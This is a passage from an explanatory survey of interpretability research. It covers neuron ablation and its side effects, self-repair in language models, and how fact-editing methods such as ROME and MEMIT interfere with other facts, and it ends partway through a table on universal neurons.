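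Attention can store facts as well. In another experiment, Garcia and colleagues compared two groups of transformers. The first had to use whichever fact-storing layer was inserted, while the second only had to answer correctly about the facts they were trained on. For most kinds of layer, the second group stored roughly two to eight times as many facts with the same number of MLP weights. The researchers infer that the attention weights had learned some of the facts, which fits Geva and colleagues' finding that attention heads can link subjects with attributes.

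None of this shows that ordinary training produces the same arrangement. Garcia and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, one can rewrite any MLP layer as a Hebbian memory, but this is also true of a layer that stores no facts. They also found that the number of weights needed to store input-output pairs grows at the predicted rate when the pairs come from a middle layer of Qwen3-0.6B, a small pretrained model. However, they built a new layer to store those pairs and did not examine how the model's own weights store them.

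## What else changes when a neuron is switched off?

If several facts or features share a neuron, switching it off should affect all of them. The example of French, law and cookery sharing two neurons shows the size of the effect in the simplest case.

A feature's score is the dot product of the activations with that feature's direction. When a text contains only feature j, at strength 1, the activations equal feature j's direction. The score is then the sum of the direction's squared weights, w₁ⱼ² + w₂ⱼ² + … + wₙⱼ², which equals 1 because the direction has length 1. Setting neuron i to zero removes the term wᵢⱼ² from this sum, so the score falls by that amount.

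| Feature present | Loss without neuron 1 | Loss without neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| French | 100% | 0% |
| Law | 25% | 75% |
| Cookery | 25% | 75% |
| Sum | 150% | 150% |

Each feature's squared weights add up to 1 across all the neurons, so the losses for m features add up to m across n neurons, or m/n per neuron on average. If the directions spread evenly over the space, as they do in the triangle, every neuron's total is exactly m/n. Mathematicians call such an arrangement a tight frame.

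No feature can lose more than 100% of its score, so in a layer with more features than neurons, the average neuron must affect more than one feature. But the side effects may be too small to notice. With 1,000 neurons and 10,000 features, the losses from switching off a neuron add up to 1,000% on average. That total could be 100% from the French feature and about 0.09% from each of the other 9,999, or 50% from each of 20 features.

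The calculation is idealised. It assumes that only one feature is present, that the network reads each feature along its own direction, that zero is a neutral value and that later layers do not react.

If we drop only the first assumption, switching off a neuron can raise the score for another concept. A French contract gives activations of (0.5, 0.87), and French and law each score about 0.5. Switching off neuron 1 lowers French to 0 but raises law to 0.75, because it also removes the interference from French.

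A lower score also doesn't always mean a wrong answer, as the example with the three capitals showed.

Language models can lose many neurons with little visible damage. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) reports that masking up to 1,000 random MLP neurons changed perplexity only moderately, but that altering a handful of critical neurons elsewhere severely impaired the model.

### Overall accuracy and single classes

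Researchers first argued about side effects in image classifiers. If a unit that responds to one class is important, removing it should do more damage than removing an unselective one. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this in three networks by setting one unit at a time to zero. They measured selectivity as

selectivity = (a − b) / (a + b)

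where a is the unit's average activation on the class that activates it most, and b is its average activation on all other classes. A unit with averages of 3 and 1 scores 0.5, and a unit that responds to only one class scores 1.

Selective units were no more important than others. In a small network for handwritten digits, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was 0.095. In a network for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. Most of that negative correlation came from the early layers, and there was none in later layers. Morcos and colleagues concluded that trying to understand networks through their most selective units may be misleading.

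In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) measured the damage to each class separately as well as to all classes together. One unit in a network that sorted photographs into 365 kinds of place responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered accuracy by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy for the waterfall class by 50 points.

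Every class had the same number of test images, so the overall loss is the average of the class losses. An average loss of 0.2 points across 365 classes adds up to about 73 points, and youth hostels and bedrooms account for 38 of them. The other 35 or so are the net effect on the remaining classes, a few of which improved slightly.

The two studies are compatible. Suppose removing unit A lowers accuracy on one class by 50 points and leaves the other 364 unchanged, while removing unit B lowers accuracy on every class by half a point. Overall accuracy falls by 0.14 points without A and by 0.5 without B. By that measure, the unselective unit B matters more than three times as much, although removing it hardly affects any single class. Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern in their own networks, where removing a more selective unit lowered overall accuracy less but hurt the worst-affected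 class more.

They also compared units with random directions by rotating the layer's activation space, setting one of the new coordinates to zero and rotating back. Removing a random direction did less damage to the worst-affected class than removing a unit did, so the units' own axes are somewhat special here.

A unit's label gave some indication of which class would suffer most when the unit was switched off. A simple classifier used how well each unit matched a list of visual concepts to predict the worst-affected class, and it was right for 39% of units in networks it had not been trained on. This is far above chance with 365 classes, though the classifier was still wrong for most units.

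None of this means that each class has its own unit. Zhou and colleagues removed units one after another, each time choosing the one whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. Removing five units lowered that accuracy by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing random units made almost no difference, but this is a weak comparison because the researchers had selected the other units for their effect on accuracy.

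How much a network depends on single units also varies with its training. Zhou and colleagues found that dropout, which switches off random units during training, spread information about each class over more units. Morcos and colleagues found that networks trained on shuffled labels, which they could only memorise, lost accuracy much faster as units were removed than networks trained on correct labels. Memorised associations might therefore be especially sensitive to ablation, although these networks were small image classifiers, not language models recalling facts.

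Ablation also can't show whether a network needed to develop selective units. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) points out that ablation tests a network that learned to work with the unit in place. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that selectivity matters for learning early in training, an effect that ablating the finished network would not reveal.

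### Switching off only part of a neuron's range

If a neuron takes different values for different concepts, an experimenter might be able to remove one concept without affecting the others. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, tried this in language models that sorted texts into classes, such as news topics. They calculated the average and standard deviation of a neuron's activation for each class, then set the neuron to zero only when its activation was within 2.5 standard deviations of the average for the class they wanted to remove.

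The "neurons" in this experiment are coordinates of the model's hidden state near the last layer, not MLP neurons. The experiment also masked many at once, 30% of them in Llama-3.2-3B and 50% in GPT-2. It therefore tests whether ranges reduce side effects, not what any single neuron does.

The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for the class they tried to remove (the target) and for the other classes.

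| Model and texts | Target, full masking | Others, full masking | Target, range masking | Others, range masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, news topics | −87.1 | −15.5 | −84.9 | −6.3 |
| GPT-2, emotions | −73.5 | −10.3 | −73.7 | −4.4 |
| GPT-2, encyclopaedia topics | −81.0 | −15.4 | −78.2 | −1.5 |
| Llama, news topics | −93.4 | −66.0 | −93.5 | −48.4 |
| Llama, emotions | −79.5 | −69.6 | −79.7 | −59.4 |
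| Llama, encyclopaedia topics | −99.2 | −91.2 | −98.6 | −66.3 |

By design, range masking affects the target almost as much as full masking does, because the range covers almost all of the target's activations. Range masking reduced the side effects in every row, but in Llama they remained very large. It did better on ordinary text, raising Llama's perplexity on Wikipedia from 7.0 to only about 8, while full masking raised it to between 11.6 and 12.8.

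Some improvement is unsurprising, since range masking changes fewer activations. But it still changes activations from other classes that fall within the range. Haider and colleagues use a wide range, although they describe the overlap between classes as limited. If two classes have bell-shaped distributions with the same spread and averages two standard deviations apart, the range for one class also covers about 69% of the other's activations. The averages would have to be about five standard deviations apart for the overlap to be negligible.

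Accuracy can also hide the effect on the target, as in the grammar tests on BERT. Full masking lowered the average probability BERT assigned to the correct encyclopaedia topic by 79 percentage points, but lowered its accuracy by only 3.

### When zero is not neutral

Setting a neuron to zero can do damage even if the neuron carries no information about the input, because it removes any constant baseline that later layers rely on. This effect is missing from the arithmetic at the start of this section, where zero means no signal.

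*Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) explains how mean ablation differs from zero ablation. Fixing a neuron's output at a constant is equivalent to deleting the neuron and adding a suitable constant to the inputs of the next layer. Mean ablation adds this constant, but zero ablation does not.

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that a few values in the models' hidden states are enormous and hardly vary between inputs. Setting them to zero raised perplexity drastically. For comparison, the researchers also zeroed the same number of ordinary values. They then tried replacing the enormous values with their averages, and concluded from the result that these values work like constants built into the model. Zeroing alone might have suggested that they carried vital information about the text.

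Replacing a unit's activation with its average (mean ablation) can do more damage than setting it to zero. Morcos and colleagues found this in their CIFAR-10 networks. One possible reason is that a ReLU unit may be inactive on most images. If its activation is 10 on 5% of images and 0 on the rest, its average is 0.5, a value it never has. Mean ablation would then change its activation on every image, and zero ablation on only 5%. The finding did not hold in general in the 2018 study of cumulative ablation, where the better choice depended on the activation function, the training method and the order in which units were removed. Haider and colleagues found that replacing whole coordinates with a mean in Llama raised perplexity more than zeroing them. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) optimises the replacement constant instead of using zero or the mean.

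Any fixed replacement can also do more than remove a signal. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, use pairs of true and false statements that differ only in the detail that makes one of them false. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 on the true version and 1 on the false one. The midpoint, 2, favours neither. They describe any replacement value as a dose, which in this case is the value minus 2:

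| Neuron set to | Dose | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | The normal signal for "true" |
| 2 | 0 | No signal either way |
| 1 | −1 | The normal signal for "false" |
| 0 | −2 | Twice the normal signal for "false" |

Zeroing this neuron would exaggerate the opposite signal. If the two activations were 1 and −1, zeroing would remove the signal exactly. Two neurons that have the same function can therefore appear to differ in importance only because zero falls at different points in their activation ranges.

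### When later layers compensate

Ablation can also make an important component seem unimportant when later layers compensate. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues studied this in *The Hydra Effect* (2023), using a 7-billion-parameter version of Google DeepMind's language model Chinchilla. On 1,209 prompts about facts, they replaced the output of one layer at a time with that layer's output on another prompt.

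"The Hydra Effect" compares two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the score of the model's preferred answer, with everything else held fixed. The total effect is how much that score changes when the layer is ablated and later layers recompute their outputs. If later layers build on the ablated layer's output, the total effect should be at least as large as the direct effect, but for most layers and prompts it was smaller.

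McGrath and colleagues found two reasons for the recovery. After they ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more to the answer. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, also lowered it less when the attention layer that promoted it was missing. Together, these two responses produced the recovery of about 70% in the middle layers mentioned earlier.

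McGrath and colleagues suggest that networks are more likely to compensate for the loss of more important components, and that the results of Morcos and colleagues should be interpreted with this in mind. A selective unit might seem unimportant when it is switched off because the rest of the network compensates for it. But McGrath and colleagues did not test image classifiers, so this remains a possibility.

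Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single attention heads on ordinary text rather than factual prompts. They measured self-repair as the part of a head's direct effect that remains after ablation. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the right word's score, but ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, the model has repaired 0.3, or 60%. Ablating many of the heads in later layers led to some self-repair, but the amount varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes the model overcompensated, and the right word scored higher than before.

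Part of the repair is a side effect of normalisation. Before the model converts the residual stream into word scores, it divides the stream by a number proportional to the stream's length. Ablating a head usually makes the stream shorter, so the model divides by a smaller number and every remaining contribution grows. Suppose the right word has a score of 10, the head supplied 0.5 of it, and the smaller divisor increases everything else by 2%. The remaining 9.5 becomes 9.69, so the score falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, even though no other component's output has changed. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this makes up for roughly 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but stress that the figure is imprecise.

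Zero ablation tends to change the residual stream's length the most. Zeroing one attention head shrank the normalisation divisor on every token examined, while resampling that head shrank it on 91% of tokens. Zeroing another head could raise the correct word's score even when the head had been contributing to it. Balogh found that zeroing 20 neurons in GPT-2's last MLP layer made correct answers more likely. Normalisation may therefore have contributed to that result, since no other layers follow those neurons.

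Some of the repair comes from individual neurons that counteract an earlier component. If a head adds 1 to a word's score and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 in response to the head, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3. In Llama-7B, a single neuron in the last MLP layer made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. But the neurons differed between prompts. For a head in a smaller model, no neuron was among the top ten for repair on more than 16% of tokens.

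### Does the model react to the damage?

"Self-repair" can occur without the model detecting a fault and responding to it, despite what the name suggests. A neuron that always counteracts a signal has less to counteract once that signal is gone. Ahmad and colleagues tested this explanation by intervening on individual MLP neurons, which the two earlier studies did not do.

Ahmad and colleagues had four chat models judge whether statements were true. In each model, giving one or two neurons the values they had on the opposite statement reduced the model's preference for the right verdict by 53% to 57%. In Llama-3-8B, a single neuron was enough. The researchers conclude that these neurons account for more than half of the effect, but the swap reverses the neurons' signal rather than just removing it. If the preference changes in proportion, removing the signal would reduce it by only a little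 over a quarter, which is still a lot for one or two neurons.

The researchers then set the neurons to a series of doses and measured how much other components contributed to the verdict. These components were MLP neurons and directions in attention and MLP layers, chosen because their weights promote or suppress words for truth or falsehood. Of the 81 that the main neurons could influence, 52 opposed the main neurons' effect and 16 reinforced it. One opposing neuron in Gemma-2-9B lowered the preference for the right verdict by 2.1 in a normal run. As the researchers weakened and then reversed the main neurons' signal, this effect shrank to zero and eventually reversed.

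The contribution of these components changed roughly linearly with the signal over the normal range of activations. If they were backups that switch on after a failure, it should have stayed flat until the signal dropped below some level. Lines fitted to three doses also predicted the results at doses in between fairly well, though other smooth curves might have done so too. This is good evidence that the opposition was there before the ablation. The evidence comes from one kind of task and from components chosen because they were likely to be involved, so opposition may be less common elsewhere. In GPT-2 small, on a task about identifying names, seven of the ten attention heads tested also responded linearly, and all seven opposed the signal.

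In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream on ordinary text, without ablating anything. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, the two contributions pointed in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 (−1 would mean exactly opposite). If both contributions have the same length, the second layer cancels about a fifth of what the first added. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models did not show this pattern. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction to match.

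A neuron's output vector may overstate the neuron's lasting influence even in an intact model, because the next layer may remove part of what the neuron writes. Ablation can then understate the neuron's contribution, because switching off the neuron also ends this removal, and the two changes partly cancel.

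## What else changes when a fact is edited in the weights?

Editing a fact permanently changes a model's weights, whereas ablation leaves them unchanged. ROME adjusts the output vectors of nearly all the neurons in one MLP layer, so an edit's side effects on another fact depend on how similar the two facts' activation patterns are across the whole layer.

### How ROME and MEMIT write facts

To make a model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME changes the layer's output weights so that the subject's key, k\*, produces a new output, v\*. Meng and colleagues compute k\* by averaging the key for "Space Needle" over 50 short random prefixes. They then search for a v\* that makes the model answer "Paris". To preserve the model's general representation of the subject, they penalise changes in how it continues "Space Needle is a".

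If W is the matrix whose columns are the neurons' output vectors, the layer's output for activations k is Wk, and the edit is

new W = W + (v\* − Wk\*) (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

The matrix C describes how the neurons' activations vary together in ordinary text, and Meng and colleagues estimated it from Wikipedia. The edit disturbs the layer's outputs on such text less than any other change that makes k\* produce v\*. It adds a multiple of the same vector, v\* − Wk\*, to each neuron's output vector.

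*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduced MEMIT, which writes thousands of facts at once and spreads the change over several layers (layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J). *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) describes ROME and MEMIT as versions of the same objective. ROME requires the new fact to fit exactly, while MEMIT minimizes the total error over old and new facts.

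### Why other facts move

The new weights apply to every input. If another input has the key k, ROME changes the layer's output for it by

(v\* − Wk\*) × (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

The first factor is the full change made for the Space Needle. The second is a single number, the overlap between the two keys. It is 1 for the edited subject and 0 for a key that the edit doesn't affect. If the key for another landmark has an overlap of 0.1, the output for that landmark moves a tenth as far in the same direction. If the overlap is negative, the output moves in the opposite direction.

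The two-neuron layer that stores three capitals shows how this can spoil an answer. Its keys form a triangle, and any two have an overlap of −0.5. Suppose ROME makes Berlin the capital of France by swapping the scores of Paris and Berlin for that question.

| Question about | Paris, before → after | Berlin, before → after | Rome, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 1 → −0.5 | −0.5 → 1 | −0.5 → −0.5 |
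| Germany | −0.5 → 0.25 | 1 → 0.25 | −0.5 → −0.5 |
| Italy | −0.5 → 0.25 | −0.5 → −1.25 | 1 → 1 |

The edit works for France and leaves the answer for Italy correct, but Paris and Berlin are now tied for Germany.

Small overlaps matter once there are many edits. Suppose 100 edits of equal size each have an overlap of 0.1 with some other fact, and their effects have random signs. The squares of the effects add up to 100 × 0.1² = 1, so together they typically disturb that fact about as much as one edit made directly to it. If the effects all had the same sign, they would add up to ten such edits.

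### Side effects of a single edit

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a collection of false statements they compiled for the purpose. After each edit, they checked whether the model found the new answer more probable than the old one, both for the original wording and for paraphrases. They also checked whether the old answer stayed more probable for similar subjects, where it is still true. The table shows the percentage of cases in which GPT-2 XL passed each test.

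| Editing method | Original wording | Paraphrases | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |
| Knowledge neurons | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |

ROME did little visible damage to facts about similar subjects. Dai and colleagues' method of editing knowledge neurons did more damage, although it seldom produced the new answer.

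The test for similar subjects can miss damage because it counts a change only when the new answer becomes more probable than the old one. After ROME edits, the old answer's average lead in probability fell by about a sixth, from 5.0 to 4.2 percentage points. The prompts also mention only the similar subject. A stricter test would mention the edited subject earlier in the text, where attention could copy the new answer into the response to the wrong question.

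Even a successful edit can lead the model to make up other details. After Meng and colleagues changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine. It still described another physicist, Robert Millikan, as working in astronomy. Making the same edit with MEND, which uses a second network to compute the weight changes, led the model to describe Millikan as a medical researcher.

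### Consequences that an edit misses

An edit can also change too little. If a model is edited to name a country's new president, its answer to "Where was the president born?" should change too. Cohen and colleagues tested such "ripple effects" in 2023. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli, 2024) cites their work as evidence that models don't use edited facts consistently.

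The overlap formula explains some of these failures. ROME writes the new fact under the edited subject's key, so the edit has little effect on a question about the same fact that uses a different name. This fits the symmetry test described earlier, where changing Canada's capital to Rome often did not change how the model completed "Rome is the capital of".

Other questions do name the edited subject but require a further step. If an edit changes the sport of the athlete Mark Trumbo, for example, the model should also change its answer when asked which country his sport comes from. *ACE* reports that existing editors do much worse on such questions. It attributes this to the way neurons for the intermediate answer, here the sport, activate later neurons that supply the next fact. Its method edits both the earlier and the later layers, and it reports accuracy 9.44% higher than the best earlier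 method on GPT-J and 37.46% higher on Qwen3-8B. Leaving the later layers unedited reduced its performance by 40.45%, compared with 16.51% for the earlier ones.

An edit can even work when the prompt is a question but fail when it is a sentence to complete. Gupta and colleagues edited facts from zsRE, a collection of questions and answers, and then gave the model sentences to complete. The model failed to complete the sentence correctly in about 70% of the cases where the edit had worked for the question. After one edit to GPT-2 XL, the model answered "1904" when asked for Martha Neumark's date of birth, but continued "Martha Neumark was born on" with a date in 1869. High scores on the wording used for the edit can therefore greatly overstate how well an editing method would work in normal use.

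### Forgetting after many edits

To see how side effects accumulate, Gupta and colleagues applied ROME to GPT-J and GPT-2 XL one fact at a time. They used four random samples of 1,000 CounterFact statements, with no subject repeated within a sample. As they edited, they tested whether the model still recalled earlier edits and how well it did on sentiment, paraphrase, inference and grammar tasks, using 200 examples for each task.

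At first almost every new edit succeeded, but the model slowly forgot earlier edits, made more errors about similar subjects and got worse at the four tasks. Then, after 100 to 1,000 edits, it suddenly forgot most of the edited facts and could no longer do the tasks. Gu and colleagues also found that editing can harm general abilities (*Model Editing Can Hurt General Abilities of Large Language Models*, 2024).

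A single edit can cause the sudden collapse seen under ROME. Gupta and colleagues applied each edit that had triggered a collapse to a fresh model, and each one disabled that model too. On average, these edits moved the layer's weights about 400 times as far as normal edits did.

*Rebuilding ROME* (2024) traces these edits to a mismatch in the code. ROME's formula uses k\* in several places, but the code used the averaged key in some of them and a key computed without the random beginnings in others. The divisor k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\* is always positive when both keys are the same, but it can come close to zero when they differ, which makes the weight change enormous. Using the same kind of key throughout made the changes orders of magnitude smaller and removed the disabling edits.

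*Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (2024) found the same mismatch. It also found that the unusual way models represent the first token of a text contributes to collapse. A one-token subject with nothing before it is the first token, so its two keys can differ greatly. The paper's fix prevented collapse after single edits, but the paper did not examine collapse after many edits.

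MEMIT provides better evidence that damage builds up. Gupta and colleagues used it to make 2,000 edits to GPT-J, again one at a time. The model forgot only about a third as many edited facts as with ROME, and its performance on the four tasks held up. Catastrophic forgetting began after roughly 1,400 edits, at the same time as sudden jumps in the edited weights. But the edit that triggered this collapse caused nothing similar when it was the first edit made to a fresh model, so the earlier edits must have contributed.

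The editing method also matters. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues wrote 10,000 zsRE facts into GPT-J. They used MEMIT to write all the facts at once and ROME to write them one after another.

| Editor | Edited facts | Edited facts, paraphrased | Unrelated facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 25.8% | 27.0% |
| MEMIT | 96.7% | 89.7% | 26.6% |
| ROME | 21.0% | 19.6% | 0.9% |

MEMIT seems to have left random, unrelated facts almost untouched, but the unedited model knew only 27% of them. Meng and colleagues had already warned in the ROME paper that testing random facts is not a sensitive measure of damage, because errors are more likely for subjects similar to the edited one.

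### Is superposition the cause?

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, argue that superposition is the fundamental reason models break down after many edits. They derived the overlap formula for a series of edits, then measured the pairwise overlaps between the keys of 128 facts in every layer of 11 models, from GPT-2 small to the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2.

Every layer had some nonzero overlaps. Most were close to zero, with positive and negative values averaging out, but a few were very large. Within the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2 families, overlaps tended to be more concentrated around zero in larger models.

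The largest overlaps are between related or similarly named subjects. In the first layer of GPT-J, the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky and the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky had an overlap of 1.00, as did "Windows 8.1" and "Mac OS X 10.1". Hu and colleagues conclude that editing Mayakovsky's native language in that layer would also change Bukovsky's. ROME takes its key from a name's last token, and the names in each pair end alike. In the first layer, that key may mostly reflect the ending, because later layers have not yet combined it with the rest of the name. ROME and MEMIT usually edit later layers, where such pairs may be easier to tell apart.

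Hu and colleagues state that interference grows in proportion to the number of edits, which would require the effects to point mostly in the same direction. They also found that overlaps average out to zero, which suggests that interference grows more slowly, with the square root of the number of edits, as in the example with 100 edits.

The measurements are good evidence that edits interfere with one another, but weaker evidence that superposition causes the interference. Two inputs can have overlapping activation patterns even if every feature has its own neuron. If neuron 1 responds only to French and neuron 2 only to law, a French novel and a French contract both activate neuron 1, so an edit made for one will usually affect the other.

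Some overlap is also unavoidable whenever a layer produces more distinct activation patterns than it has neurons. If C covers N equally distinctive keys in a layer with n neurons, the average squared overlap between two of them is

(N − n) / (n(N − 1))

For the three capitals and two neurons this gives 1/4, the square of −0.5. When N is much larger than n, the average approaches 1/n, so a typical overlap in GPT-2 small, with 3,072 neurons per layer, would be about 0.018. Larger models have more neurons per layer, so we would expect their overlaps to be smaller whether or not they store facts in superposition. A more direct test of the explanation would be to edit one fact in each pair and check whether the damage to the other is proportional to their overlap.

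Typical overlaps also seem too small to explain a sudden collapse. In GPT-2 XL, which has 6,400 neurons per layer, 100 equal edits with random signs would disturb an average fact by about 12% of a full edit, and 1,000 edits by about 40%. That could cause gradual forgetting, especially of facts about closely related subjects, but not the loss of nearly everything after one more edit. The estimate assumes that edits stay the same size, but their size may change once earlier edits have disturbed the layer.

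### Other explanations

Gupta and colleagues attribute the collapse to the growing distance between the edited weights and the original ones. The rest of the model was trained with the original layer, and at some point it no longer works with the changed layer's output. This explanation is compatible with interference between facts, because many edits together change the outputs for more and more inputs. But it also implies that limiting the size of the changes should delay a collapse even if the keys overlap as much as before.

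Two other papers on long series of edits give different explanations. In *WilKE*, which preceded their work on superposition, Hu, Cao and colleagues describe damage that builds up slowly and damage that appears suddenly. They attribute both mainly to a mismatch between a fact and the layer chosen for editing, and propose choosing the layer separately for each fact. In *Can We Continually Edit Language Models?*, Li and Chu find that models retain fewer edited facts as edits accumulate. They attribute this partly to interference from redundant parameters, meaning unnecessary changes to weights.

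### Protecting the other facts

If overlap causes the damage, an editing method could make only changes that don't overlap with the facts it should preserve. AlphaEdit (Fang et al., 2025) does this by projecting each change onto the null space of the preserved knowledge, which contains the directions in which the preserved keys have no component. The projected change does not alter the layer's output for those keys.

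This works only if the preserved keys leave some directions unused. In the two-neuron layer, the keys for Germany and Italy already span both dimensions, so no direction is left for France. The key for France is minus the sum of the other two, so keeping the outputs for Germany and Italy unchanged also keeps the output for France unchanged. In a real layer that stores many facts, an editor may have to treat directions that the preserved keys use only slightly as free, and accept some damage to the preserved facts.

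However, preserving every output exactly is a stricter requirement than preserving every answer. The two-neuron layer could answer Berlin for both France and Germany and Rome for Italy if someone recomputed all its output weights together. Berlin could score 1, 1 and −2 for France, Germany and Italy, Rome −0.5, −0.5 and 1, and Paris 0 throughout. Sharing neurons therefore restricts edits added one at a time more than it restricts which facts the layer can hold.

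Garcia and colleagues found a large gap of this kind in their one-layer transformer, which stored who wrote each book. They revised 10% of its facts and scored each editing method on whether the new answers appeared, carried over to paraphrases and left the other facts intact. The best existing editor they tested, AlphaEdit, scored 0.55, while replacing the whole MLP layer with one trained on the full revised list scored 0.999. With a layer they constructed instead of trained, the best existing editor scored about 0.85 and replacement scored more than 0.98.

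The comparison favours replacement because Garcia and colleagues had a complete list of what the layer should store, which nobody has for a pretrained language model. The layer was also used only to store these facts, so AlphaEdit may have had fewer free directions than it would in a large model.

### Editors that survive thousands of edits

Some newer editors keep working over many more edits than ROME did. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Edits, More Stable*, studied two of them, UltraEdit and RLEdit, over 20,000 edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. For each edit, both methods record the edited layer's activations and the gradient of the model's error with respect to the layer's output, which indicates how that output should change. They then normalise these values by subtracting a running average and dividing by a running standard deviation. When Ma and colleagues removed this step, performance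 collapsed.

Normalisation may help because of how edits accumulate. If all the gradients share a component, its effect grows in proportion to the number of edits. Subtracting the average removes much of this component, and what remains is more likely to have random signs. The editors also penalise large weight changes. Ma and colleagues prove that normalisation combined with this penalty makes successive changes nearly orthogonal and keeps their size bounded. The proof assumes that the gradients' average and spread change less and less as editing goes on. They could not check this directly, but their running estimates of both settled.

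In a second experiment, they made only the later half of the edits and compared the results with those for the same edits in the full series. The later edits worked better when the earlier ones came first, probably because the editor had better estimates of the average and spread by then. If each edit only added interference, the earlier ones should have made the later ones harder.

These results suggest that overlap between facts does not inevitably ruin a model after many edits. Interference may still have contributed to the earlier failures, since making changes nearly orthogonal is a way of reducing it. The comparison with those failures is also imperfect, because Ma and colleagues made about 100 edits per step, whereas Gupta and colleagues made one at a time.

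## Which neurons have a single, well-tested function?

The best-supported cases include neurons that mark the language of a text and neurons that adjust a model's confidence. Researchers chose these neurons using one kind of evidence and then confirmed their function with another. Claims that single neurons hold facts, however, have done badly when tested.

### Neurons for French and German

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) used sparse probes, which predict a property from at most k neurons. Setting k = 1 identifies the neuron that best predicts the property by itself. They probed for over 100 properties in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and scored the probes on held-out examples.

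For properties of a whole text, such as its language, the probes used each neuron's average activation over the text. An average can't distinguish a neuron for French from a neuron for French nouns, so the researchers also recorded activations on every token. They found a neuron that was active almost only on French text. Another fired on the word "return" in Go code, but not in other programming languages.

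They then set each neuron to zero and measured the model's loss, which rises as its next-token predictions get worse. Without the French neuron, the smallest model's loss on French text rose by 8% on average, while its loss on other kinds of text hardly changed. The sentiment unit was never tested for side effects in this way. In the largest model, which has about 524,000 neurons compared with the smallest model's 12,000, setting one neuron to zero raised the loss on French by only 0.2%. Larger models may spread the information over more neurons, or their later layers may compensate better for the missing neuron.

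The label "French" is approximate, since the neuron also fires on French names in other languages. Gurnee and colleagues stress that they can't rule out responses to very rare features. A probe can easily miss other responses. Another of their neurons identified the titles of scientific papers with an F1 score above 0.95, but titles accounted for less than half of its activations. The rest were on section headings, which are rare in a random sample of text.

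*Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models* (2023) followed a German neuron through training. The neuron appeared early, at about the same time as the model learned to predict many common three-token German sequences. Ablating it at that stage barely affected those predictions, so a neuron can respond to a language well before the model relies on it. The effect of ablation grew from 0.4% at the model's 20th saved version to over 10% at the 100th, as later neurons came to use its signal.

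### Word pairs that need several neurons

The same probes gave a very different result for word pairs in early layers. Gurnee and colleagues tested 21 pairs, such as "social security", whose meaning changes when the words appear together. For each pair, they found many neurons that almost perfectly distinguished it from phrases containing only one of the two words. But in a broader collection of text, these neurons also fired for a huge variety of unrelated phrases.

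The top examples would also have been misleading for a neuron that fires on "prime factors" and many other phrases. In a search of 10 billion tokens, 16 of its top 20 examples were German words beginning with "Schönhe".

Three such neurons together can still identify "social security". Suppose each has an activation of 1 on this phrase and 100 others, but no other phrase activates more than one of them. The sum is then 3 for "social security" and at most 1 for anything else. In the real model, the sum of three neurons' activations separated the pair almost perfectly from every other token combination the researchers observed. This is close to what the superposition hypothesis predicts.

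### Neurons that recur in separately trained models

If a neuron has a useful function, training might produce a similar neuron each time. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared five GPT-2-style models that differed only in their random starting point. For each neuron in one model, they found the neuron in each other model whose activations correlated most strongly with its own over 100 million tokens. As a baseline, they repeated the search after randomly rotating the axes of the other models' layers. They called a neuron universal if its average best correlation was more than 0.5 above this baseline.

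In the medium-sized model, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons passed the test, or about 1.3%. The share was similar in a small Pythia model and 4.2% in the small GPT-2. The threshold is arbitrary, and passing was easier because the models shared their architecture and training data. A neuron that fails may still have a function, but Gurnee and colleagues take the low share as further evidence that neurons are the wrong unit for explaining most of what a network does.

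Most universal neurons had a clear interpretation, and many belonged to a few families. The researchers defined some families by what activates the neurons and others by how the neurons' output vectors affect the scores of possible next words.

| Family | What the neurons do | Where they are most common |
|---|---|---|
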